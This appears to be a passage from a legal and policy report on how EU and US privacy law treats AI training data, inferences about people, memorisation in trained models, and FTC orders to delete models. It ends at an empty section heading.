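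Under the exception, as Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) explain it, a developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data. If it still found some in its datasets or model, it would have to remove the data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent it from being used to produce outputs, being disclosed or reaching third parties.

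The May 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, narrows the exception to "incidental and residual" data. A developer may keep the data it finds only if erasing it is impossible or would take "manifestly disproportionate" effort, such as re-engineering the model. The developer must also check regularly that its protections work and document the results. The exception does not apply to companies that need sensitive data for their purpose, or to sensitive data that users type into a running model.

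The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the position keeps the main elements, under which sensitive data may be present only incidentally and the company must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

This duty would be the closest thing in the GDPR to an explicit rule on what a model may output, but it covers only data that was in the training set. If a model has memorised a web page that gives a man's name and HIV status, the company would have to erase that information or stop the model from producing it. If the page was never in the training data and the model infers his status from posts about clinic visits that a user pastes in, there is no leftover record for the duty to protect. The ordinary prohibition in Article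 9 would apply to that inference, and the new exception would not cover it. This is stricter on paper, but the company would have no duty to look for such inferences or document its checks.

The exception is also hard to apply under the Court's broad reading of Article 9. A developer can search for explicit statements about health, but if sensitive data includes everything from which a reader could deduce a belief or an illness, nobody could find and erase it all. The draft partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to erase only the data they identify. That wording could benefit developers who don't search thoroughly, although the draft's requirement of effective measures throughout the system's life is meant to prevent this.

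In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia opposed an exception for a single technology, arguing that the GDPR should be technologically neutral. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* likewise calls for a more neutral solution.

A second clause, which has attracted more criticism, would state in the GDPR that companies may process ordinary personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European data protection authorities called this unnecessary because they had already accepted that ground in their opinion on AI models. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would generally override people's rights. Cornelißen reads the clause more mildly because companies would still have to weigh their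 interests against those of the people affected, who would keep a right to object. The May draft supports the milder reading, since it makes an exception where the person's interests prevail. Neither version of the clause would lift Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections were mainly about cookies and trade secrets. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, after European data protection authorities had opposed it.

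Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June 2026, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, by noyb's count in *Ranking* (2026). Once Parliament has adopted its position, it must agree on a common text with the Council and Commission, so for now Article 9 applies to AI developers without the new exception.

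## Which American privacy laws cover inferred data?

Washington State requires a retailer to get a customer's consent before predicting from her shopping records whether she is pregnant, and so does Colorado, with a narrow exception. California allows the prediction without consent but requires the retailer to show it to her on request. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, does not apply to the retailer's prediction, although it protects the same fact in her doctor's files.

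### California: a right to see the prediction

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 was the first American statute to name inferences as personal information, according to Blanke (2022). It covers inferences that a business draws from other data, such as purchases, locations or browsing, "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, for example, her characteristics, preferences, behaviour or predispositions. The statute's definition of an inference includes "assumptions", so a score predicting that a consumer is pregnant is personal information even if she isn't.

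The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to know what information a business has collected about them. In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), California Attorney General Rob Bonta and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee concluded that this right extends to inferences the business made itself, such as a score generated from a customer's purchases. They reasoned that the right covers information collected "about" the consumer, not only from her, and that a business adds to this information when it creates an inference. Attorney General opinions do not bind the courts, though judges usually give them weight.

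Under the opinion, an inference is covered only if the business drew it from a kind of data the statute lists and uses it to predict something significant about the person. A shop that looks up a customer's nine-digit ZIP code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it doesn't meet the second condition, because it has built no profile. A pregnancy score meets both. Bonta and Lee mention pregnancy as a label that can be especially painful when it is wrong or out of date.

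The retailer can keep its formula secret, but it must normally disclose the resulting score. If it claims the score is also a trade secret, it has to explain and prove that claim.

She may not be able to have the score deleted, even though she can see it. The right to delete covers information that a business has collected *from* the consumer, so the distinction that gives her access to the score limits her here. She can have her purchase records deleted, with some exceptions, but the retailer can argue that the score did not come from her. She can forbid the retailer to sell the score. She can't sue if the retailer refuses a request, because the act lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to regulators.

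Since 2023 Californians have also been able to tell a business to limit its use of sensitive personal information, which includes information it collects and analyses about their health. This right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about people. It would cover a shop that used the sale of a pregnancy test to estimate a due date, but not one that recorded the sale only to handle refunds. It is less clear whether a pregnancy score based on purchases of lotion and vitamins is itself sensitive. The law firm Clark Hill treats it as an open question when a prediction becomes sensitive information (*CalPrivacy Seeks Input on AI Inference and Re-identification Risks*, 2026). The Attorney General's reasoning suggests that the score is sensitive, because he considers a business that infers a health condition to have collected it. Even then, the customer has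 to object, because the business doesn't have to ask first.

### Colorado: consent, or deletion within a day

Colorado requires the business to ask. The *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, which took effect in July 2023, define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company makes from personal data and that is "used to indicate" any of the following:

- racial or ethnic origin
- religious beliefs
- a mental or physical health condition or diagnosis
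- sex life or sexual orientation
- citizenship or citizenship status

A prediction of pregnancy very probably fits, because the rules give the example of using a visit to a reproductive health clinic to infer someone's health condition or sex life. A prediction of income or political opinion would not fit.

The rules apply to what a company does with its data. Web browsing records are not necessarily sensitive, but they become sensitive when a company uses them to infer sexual orientation.

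The Colorado Department of Law allows companies to make sensitive inferences about people over 13 without consent if they meet four conditions. The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context. The company must permanently delete the inference within 24 hours, must not share it with anyone, including its own contractors, and must not use it or the underlying data for any other purpose. It must also describe these inferences in its privacy notice. A shoe shop's app that infers a foot problem to suggest a wider fit, and deletes the inference the same day, might qualify. A retailer's pregnancy score would not, because customers don't expect one and the retailer wants to keep it for months to time its coupons.

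Consent is harder to get when an inference is about someone the company has never dealt with. Suppose a man buys prenatal vitamins with his own loyalty card and the retailer concludes that his wife is pregnant. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey argues that such cases expose a flaw in laws built on notice and consent, because a company cannot ask a person it has no contact with. The Colorado rule forbids the inference if the retailer can identify the wife and cannot get her consent, but she would have no reason to suspect that the retailer had made it anyway.

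### Washington: inferring counts as collecting

The Washington My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closest to putting inference and collection under the same rule. It defines "collect" as to "buy, rent, access, retain, receive, acquire, infer, derive, or otherwise process" health data. A company may collect such data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. A retailer must therefore get a customer's consent before predicting whether she is pregnant, since it doesn't need that prediction to sell her lotion.

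The definition of health data in Washington's My Health My Data Act includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", by machine learning or any other means, if a company processes it to link a person to a health condition. In *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), the state Attorney General's office concludes that the law protects a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" reported in the news.

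The same guidance says that buying non-prescription medicine produces health data only if the company infers something about the buyer's health from the purchase. A Washington shop can therefore keep years of purchase records without health-data consent, but it would need consent before running a model on them to infer buyers' health. In *Lindenapotheke*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for such medicine were health data whether or not the pharmacist drew any conclusion from them.

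The act also requires a company to get separate consent before sharing an inference. To sell one, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. If the woman asks the company to delete her data, it must also erase archived copies and notify everyone it shared the data with. Unlike Californians, people in Washington can sue over violations themselves.

The act has large exceptions. It does not cover government agencies, so it would not stop a state police force from making the same prediction. It excludes people acting in an employment context, so an employer's predictions about which of its workers are pregnant fall outside it. It also exempts approved research in the public interest and data that federal health, credit-reporting or financial privacy laws already govern.

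### Inferences from public information

These laws generally exclude information that is already public, but language models can infer much more from public posts. A company could argue that a conclusion based only on public information is also unprotected.

California's regulators hold that privacy law can cover inferences drawn from public records. Bonta and Lee wrote that a business must disclose such an inference even if it need not disclose the records. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, relied on the same principle in *In the Matter of Background Alert, Inc* (2025). Background Alert ran a website that compiled reports on people from birth, marriage, arrest and licensing records. It also used patterns in the records to name people who "may somehow be associated with" the subject, such as roommates and romantic partners. The agency treated those conclusions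 as personal information, so the company was a data broker and should have registered as one. The company agreed to stop working as a broker for three years or pay $50,000. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court tested the agency's reasoning.

The Colorado rules appear to give the opposite result. They define a sensitive data inference as one based on personal data, "alone or in combination with other data", and personal data excludes what a person has intentionally posted publicly online. The consent rule would therefore not seem to apply to a company that inferred an illness only from public posts, unless it added at least one private customer record.

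Washington's definition of derived health data describes the source only as "nonhealth information". It probably covers conclusions drawn from public posts, since the conclusions themselves were never public. Companies may object to any of these laws on free-speech grounds, because journalists also reason from public facts.

### Why federal health law misses the retailer

Bonta and Lee write that American privacy law developed sector by sector, with separate federal statutes for health care, finance and children's data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs health care providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. If an insurer predicts pregnancy from a customer's medical claims, HIPAA covers the prediction just as it covers a test result. HIPAA doesn't cover what a retailer infers from her groceries, because a retailer isn't a health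 care provider, a health insurer or a company that handles data for them.

Coverage under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) depends more on the source of the information. The act bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, and bars employers from using it in hiring and, with exceptions, from acquiring it. It defines genetic information mainly as the results of genetic tests on a person or their relatives, and the family's medical history. The prediction of James Watson's APOE variants from the rest of his DNA would probably qualify because the input was genetic. A model's estimate of someone's risk of Alzheimer's disease from recordings of their speech would not be genetic information, even if it was as accurate.

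| Who learns the fact, and how | HIPAA or GINA? |
|---|---|
| A clinic records a positive pregnancy test | HIPAA |
| A health insurer predicts pregnancy from claims | HIPAA |
| A retailer predicts pregnancy from shopping | Neither |
| An employer buys a genetic test showing a high risk of Alzheimer's | GINA |
| An employer's model predicts the same risk from speech | Neither |

Other federal laws can restrict how people use a prediction. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 forbids most employers from rejecting a job applicant because she is pregnant, regardless of how they found out. It would apply to an employer that bought a retailer's pregnancy score and acted on it, but the applicant would have to show that the score influenced the decision, and she may not know the score exists.

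### California's deletion platform

California's 2023 Delete Act gives residents a stronger way to erase a data broker's predictions about them than the ordinary right to delete. Through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), they can make a single request that goes to every registered broker. By mid-July 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) had registered more than 580 brokers, which had to begin processing requests on 1 August. In October, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirmed that they were doing so.

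At least once every 45 days, each broker must download a list of people who have asked for deletion. The list contains hashed email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, meaning a formula has turned each into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The broker applies the same formula to its own records. If a resulting string matches one on the list, the broker must delete the personal information it holds on that person.

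The platform covers inferences. The agency's *Text of Regulations*, in force since January 2026, requires brokers to delete inferences based "in whole or in part" on data from third parties, or on data they collected outside any deliberate interaction with the person. If a broker buys a woman's shopping history and uses it to score how likely she is to be pregnant, it must delete both the history and the score. The draft audit rules in the agency's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026) would keep inferences in the definition of what brokers must delete.

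The duty to delete applies only to data brokers, and even they may keep what a person gave them directly as a customer. The woman can therefore use DROP to erase a broker's guess about her pregnancy, but not the guess made by the retailer where she shops every week.

A broker that finds several people behind one identifier, such as a shared phone number, must stop selling their data but need not delete it. Brokers can also comply by removing identifying details instead of erasing the record. They could then keep the statistical link between certain purchases and pregnancy, and use it to score a woman for pregnancy again if they acquired new data about her. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that a broker that reacquires someone's information must delete it again in the next cycle and must not sell new information about that person in the meantime.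 A separate California law deals with personal information inside AI systems.

A broker can owe a penalty of $200 per request for each day it fails to act. In *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg calculates that ignoring 5,000 valid requests for 45 days could cost $45 million. People had submitted more than 300,000 requests before the August deadline, equal to less than 1% of California's population. Brokers may keep their inferences about everyone else unless the person contacts each broker separately.

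In August 2026, California's privacy agency announced a $116,490 fine against LocateSmarter, an Iowa data broker whose files sometimes labeled people "litigious" (CalPrivacy, 2026). The agency described inferences as a protected form of personal information, but it fined the company for registering late and for demanding part of a Social Security number from people who wanted to opt out.

### Inferences that auditors may not be able to find

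All these laws assume that someone can tell when a company has made an inference. On 5 August 2026 CalPrivacy's new Audits Division, which inspects businesses without waiting for complaints, asked researchers for help with this in *Emerging Technology, Inference, and Identifiability*. It distinguished three types of inference, which would look like this at the retailer:

| Type | Definition | At the retailer |
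|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | A model estimates how likely a fact is from observed data | A score gives a customer a 73% chance of being pregnant |
| Latent | A model draws a conclusion from hidden patterns it learned in training, which may match no single input | A recommendation system treats pregnant customers alike without a field marked "pregnant" |
| Emergent | A model gains an ability through its scale and training that nobody set out to give it | A chatbot bought to write marketing emails can also tell from an order history who is pregnant |

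Existing law handles the first type best, because the score is a record that an auditor can find and a customer can ask to see. The Colorado rules cover information used to "indicate" pregnancy, and California's statute covers information used to build a profile of it. With a latent inference, the retailer can deny doing either. An emergent ability is harder still to regulate, because a model that could infer pregnancy produces no information about a customer until someone runs it on her data. The Washington act mentions "emergent data", but it too covers only information that a company processes to link a person to a health condition.

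The division asked how auditors can detect sensitive attributes in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent people or text. One common method is to train a simpler model to predict pregnancy from the embeddings of customers whose status the auditor knows. If it succeeds, the embeddings contain that information, but this doesn't prove that the retailer's system used it. The division also asked how to measure a model's capacity to infer attributes that nobody collected or labelled, and how to distinguish a statistical correlation from a sensitive inference that a business could act on. None of the three state definitions sets a minimum probability.

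It then asked how to establish that a business acted on an inference. One method it suggested is counterfactual testing, in which an auditor changes one input and checks whether the output changes. An auditor could add zinc supplements and unscented lotion to a fictional customer's basket and see whether baby coupons arrive. If they do, the system has probably connected the products with pregnancy. But it may only have learned that people who buy these products often buy nappies later, and the retailer could argue that this is a fact about products, not a conclusion about the customer's health.

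CalPrivacy (2026) also asks about re-identification, including what standard "deidentified" data should meet when a company trains a model on it, and how to turn the attacks that security researchers use into a routine audit. The request creates no legal duties. The agency says it is looking into these questions itself because most people can't see into the systems that hold their data and so will never complain to a regulator.

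## Does a trained model legally contain the data it learned from?

Most European regulators think the answer depends on whether someone could realistically extract a person's data from the model. Suppose a hospital group trains a language model on patients' letters and sells copies. If the model contains the patients' data, the group needs a legal ground under the GDPR to keep or sell it. Its buyers need one too, patients can demand access or erasure, and sending a copy outside the EU is an export of health data. Otherwise, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, only to any personal data in what users type and what the model outputs.

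### What a model remembers

To test whether a model has memorised an item in its training data, researchers give it the words that came just before the item and check whether it continues with the item. They also give it a name and ask for that person's phone number, or ask for phone numbers without any hint. In a membership inference attack, they check whether the model assigns a text a higher probability than similar texts it has never seen. A higher probability suggests that the text was in the training data.

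In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. After a while it began to output passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries.

Earlier studies found that models memorise more when a text is repeated, when the model is larger and when the prompt quotes more of the original. These causes were hard to separate, because a sentence that appears often on the web may also be easy to predict. For *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained their own models and planted texts in the training data, including invented biographies and court cases. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens,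 which are words or pieces of words.

*Hubble* found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training set. A model remembers a password that appears once in a small collection better than one that appears once in a large collection. Models can also forget sensitive text that appears only early in training. The *Hubble* models are still much smaller than commercial ones. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* run used.

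### Remembering or guessing

A correct answer does not prove that a model remembered it. If a prompt names Anna Weber and her employer, a model may produce the right email address simply because many companies use the pattern firstname.lastname. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

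c = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

If a web page lists the fax number 030 555 0142 just before the phone number 030 555 0143, the prompt already contains the first nine of the phone number's ten digits, so c is about 0.9. A model's completion of the phone number is then very weak evidence that it memorized the number.

Luo and colleagues ran this test in 32 languages on three models whose training data is public. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each item, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The smallest, with 560 million, reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%. When the largest model succeeded, the prompt already contained on average 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number, compared with 50% and 18% when it failed. Almost no successes remained when the researchers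 counted only prompts containing less than half of the address. The models also guessed addresses for people who were not in the training data.

This is good evidence that earlier tests overstated how much contact information models store. But the three models are small by current standards, and the test can exclude an address that a model memorized if the model could also have guessed it. The result also doesn't explain the ChatGPT experiment, in which the prompt contained no clue to the passages ChatGPT produced.

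When a model gives out a person's address, it matters a good deal in law whether the model memorized the address or inferred it, though it makes little difference to that person. An inferred address was never in the model.

### Hamburg: nothing is stored

Hamburg's data protection regulator has most firmly rejected the idea that models contain personal data. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), it concluded that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data. On this view, a company can keep a model on its server without any duty under the GDPR, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. People can still demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model.

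The regulator based its argument on how models process text. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the parameters record only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The EU Court of Justice has treated information such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because it points to a particular person or to something that person owns, but the regulator reasoned that the likelihood of "ller" following "Mü" doesn't point to anyone.

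The weakness of this argument is that it would also apply to an ordinary text file. A file stores a name as numbers standing for letters, and no single letter relates to anyone either. What matters is whether the information can be recovered from the arrangement as a whole. Hamburg answers that a key can restore an encrypted file, but no key can restore the full training set from a model. That is true, but Mia Müller cares whether an attacker can get her record, not the full training set.

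The Hamburg regulator also argued that extraction takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal in Germany. It pointed out that the $200 researchers spent on ChatGPT did not cover their expertise or the nine terabytes of text they used to confirm that the passages were real. Researchers need such a collection to prove memorisation, but someone who only wants a phone number can check it by calling.

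Other German regulators disagree with Hamburg. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Baden-Württemberg's regulator considers that numbers that encode data can identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

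### The European test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected a single answer for all models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of the following are very unlikely for every person whose data went into it:

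- someone extracts her personal data from the model's parameters
- someone obtains her personal data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Regulators must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. How likely a method is depends on its cost, the time it takes, the technology available and any other information an attacker could get. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more attacks than a model that only a few employees can access. Some models fail this test automatically because they are meant to provide information about people in the training data, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice.

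The Board did not accept that encoding makes a difference, because information can relate to a person even if software is needed to read it. Regulators should ask for documents and test results rather than accept a company's claim that its model is anonymous. National regulators normally follow opinions like this one, and if one does not, the Board can make a binding decision.

The opinion also considers what happens if a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal ground:

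| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the developer runs it | Decided case by case. If a regulator orders the data deleted, the developer cannot go on using it. The unlawful start also counts against a claim of legitimate interests |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | That company must have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. Riskier uses need closer checks |
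| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | The GDPR does not apply to the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use |

The last row is the most contentious. A developer could scrape medical forums unlawfully, train a model on the posts, show that nobody can extract them and then sell the model freely. The model would keep what it had learned from the posts about how ill people write. The EDPB limits this by noting that regulators can still punish the developer for the original training. They can fine it and, where erasing part of the data isn't possible, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion does not settle when it would be proportionate to erase a model that contains no personal data. National law can be stricter. For example, Italy's data protection code forbids the use of unlawfully processed data.

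The position in the third row is still defensible. Once a model reveals nothing about the people in its training data, banning its use doesn't protect them any further, though it may deter the next developer. The case for a ban as a deterrent depends on whether fines alone are large enough.

### France: attack the model and see

The French regulator, CNIL (2025), turned this test into a procedure in July 2025. Under its guidance, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026, in English), a developer first looks for warning signs that a model has memorised information about people. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated records, unusual individuals, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and the absence of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result.

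If there are such signs, the developer attacks its own model, first with simple prompts and then with harder methods. In one of CNIL's examples, a hospital takes a language model trained on public web text and trains it further on medical reports from which it has removed the names. Simple prompts extract personal data from the web text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical data as equally easy to extract, or keep attacking to learn how well the model protects it.

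CNIL accepts that the GDPR can apply to a model that contains personal data but not to the use of a product built on it. For this to hold, the product must keep users from accessing the model, and measures such as filters on its answers must make extracting personal data very unlikely. This gives developers a reason to build good filters. The law firm VISCHER reaches a similar view in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are likely in each application.

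A developer's reasonable judgment that its model is anonymous can also become outdated. If a new attack extracts data from the model, the developer may not be at fault, but it must treat the extraction as a possible data breach, and CNIL can require it to retrain or delete the model. CNIL is working with the French cybersecurity agency and researchers on software to test whether a model processes personal data.

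### California and the Justice Department

California settled part of the question with AB 1008, which changed the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Since January 2025, the Act has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A business therefore can't refuse a customer's request just because her information is in a model's parameters.

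The words "capable of outputting" could be read broadly. In California an inference about a consumer can be personal information, and almost any chatbot can produce one if a user pastes in enough text. But the clause describes a form that personal information can take, so the information presumably has to be in the system already. On that reading, the law covers a model that has memorised a customer's address but not one that could guess she is pregnant. The law also does not specify how a business should delete one person's information from a model, which is technically difficult.

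The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, goes further for exports. It took effect in April 2025 and restricts deals that would give China, Russia and certain other countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data, such as health data on more than 10,000 people, location data from more than 1,000 devices or genomes from more than 100 people. The rule applies even if the names have been removed.

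In one of the rule's examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data. The chatbot can reproduce that data when prompted, although this isn't its main purpose. If the company knows or should know this and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to buyers the rule covers, it has made a prohibited transfer of the data. In another example, an online gambling company trains an algorithm on its customers' identifiers to find impulsive users. A US subsidiary of a company based in one of the listed countries licenses the algorithm from the gambling company so that its parent can extract the identifiers. The rule treats the licence as an illegal evasion.

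Both examples depend on the model's ability to reveal its training data. The chatbot example does not specify how many records a model has to be able to reveal, and a company would find it hard to know whether its chatbot could reveal the records of 10 patients or 10,000. The "should know" standard means a company can't avoid the rule by not testing its chatbot.

### Two copyright rulings, a week apart

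Copyright courts have faced the same question about songs and photographs. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' claims against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that it took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that this one was not, because its parameters had never stored Getty's pictures and were only the product of patterns learned from them.

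A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that this counted as a copy. Storing them as probabilities made no difference, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

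On 31 July 2026 the Munich court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song. This ruling conflicts with the London one more narrowly than The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests in describing it as a direct contradiction. Getty had argued that the developer copied its pictures while making the model, not that the model stored them. The London judge was therefore ruling on a model that everyone treated as storing no copies, while the Munich judges were ruling on one that reproduced lyrics almost word for word.

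None of this is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, MME (2026) reports, and the case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty appealed its defeat to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian dispute about Google's chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, McDermott (2026) reports in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*. The opinion does not bind the Court, but it suggests that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

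The Munich rulings weaken Hamburg's argument, because a court examined the same technology and found that a text can be stored as probabilities. They are less helpful for proving that a model stores facts about people. As PwC explains in *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. Most personal facts are short, so a correct answer that a man lives in Melbourne could come from a memorised address or from an inference based on how he writes about traffic.

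### A model that memorised nothing

All these rules depend on whether the people in the training data can be found in the model. The EDPB acknowledges that developers often design models to infer things about other people, but its test for anonymity does not cover those people. It cites the experiment in which Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 infer Reddit users' traits, but GPT-4 did so from comments the researchers supplied. A model could pass the test and still make such inferences.

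CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from where patients live, their medical history and their habits. It wants the developer to test the model, because an attacker might use its scores to learn whether a patient in the training data has cancer. Even if the developer fixes this, the model can still estimate the risk of lung cancer for a neighbour who never gave it any data. An insurer would want that estimate, though it may be less certain.

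European law still covers the neighbour when someone runs the model on her details, whatever the model's legal status. A finding that a model is anonymous therefore frees the developer to keep and sell it, but does not give the buyer permission to use it on anyone. The American export rule offers less protection. Under its examples, a company could not license a Chinese firm a chatbot that recites Americans' medical records, but it apparently could license the firm a model that had learned from the same records to recognise an illness. The firm could then run that model on data it already held about Americans.

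The line between memorising and inferring isn't always clear. In early experiments for *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained small models on conversations between invented people with random usernames. The models indirectly leaked the characters' personal traits. Privacy tests usually look only for facts that the training text states outright, such as names and addresses, so they would miss this kind of leak.

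Rules that depend on what a model contains can also reward developers for collecting more data. In the *Hubble* experiments, models trained on a larger collection memorised each planted text less well. A developer could therefore bring its model closer to legal anonymity by training it on more people's data, which would usually also make the model better at inferring things about everyone else.

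## When does a restriction on data pass to what is made from it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has ordered companies to destroy models they built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. These orders apply whether or not the model can reproduce the data, so a developer could not avoid one by proving its model anonymous. In Europe, such proof can take a model outside the GDPR. The question of whether a restriction passes to what is made from restricted material has also come up in American law on illegally obtained evidence, military secrets, trade secrets and share trading, and the rules differ in each field.

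### What the orders tell companies to destroy

Lawyers call the FTC's remedy model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits. The agency first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica. The firm had told Facebook users that it did not collect information identifying them, collected it anyway, and used it to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, sets out the wording of that order and its successors:

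| Company | What the FTC alleged | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceived Facebook users about collecting their data | Work product, including "any algorithms or equations", that came from the data "in whole or in part" |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about training face recognition on their stored photos | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the data |
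| WW International and its Kurbo app (2022) | Unlawfully gathered children's information through a weight-loss app | Nearly the same wording |
| Ring (2023) | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing and labelling the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used biased face recognition that mistook customers for criminals | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the customers' images |
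| X-Mode (2024) | Sold phone locations that could reveal visits to sensitive places | "any model, algorithm or derived data" developed from the locations, in whole or in part |

Because of the words "in whole or in part", a single unlawfully collected photograph can require a company to delete a model, and the FTC does not have to show that the photograph improved it. Ring's exception for infeasible deletion is narrow, because a company can always delete the whole model, even though removing one customer's influence from it may be infeasible.

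The term "derived data" in the X-Mode order extends the remedy to conclusions about people. If a broker infers from someone's movements that she goes to church, the label "churchgoer" is derived data and must be deleted along with the location records. The FTC used similar language in January 2025 against two more location brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) explains that Mobilewalla buys its data instead of gathering it from consumers. The original lack of consent therefore still restricted the data, and anything made from it, after a sale.

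The FTC's reasoning doesn't cover inferences from lawfully obtained data. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), who later became the agency's chairman, agreed that a company breaks the law if it sorts people into categories using data collected without their consent and then sells the categories. He disagreed with his colleagues that sorting people by sensitive traits was unfair in itself. In his view, the violation was the lack of consent, and the FTC Act does not limit what a company may infer from data it acquired lawfully. In the terms used here, he reads the act as a source rule, while his colleagues were trying to add an information rule.

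The orders also do little to limit government purchases. The Gravy order covered Venntel, the subsidiary that supplied federal agencies, but made exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

All of these orders settled cases, so no court had to decide whether the FTC may demand a model's destruction. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that one of the agency's main powers does not let it recover money that companies made unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion is still allowed after this ruling because it controls future conduct and takes no money. The agency has not used the remedy every time it could have. Amazon kept children's voice recordings unlawfully and trained its Alexa software on them. The 2023 order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but let it keep the models it had.

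### OkCupid, Clarifai and Kochava

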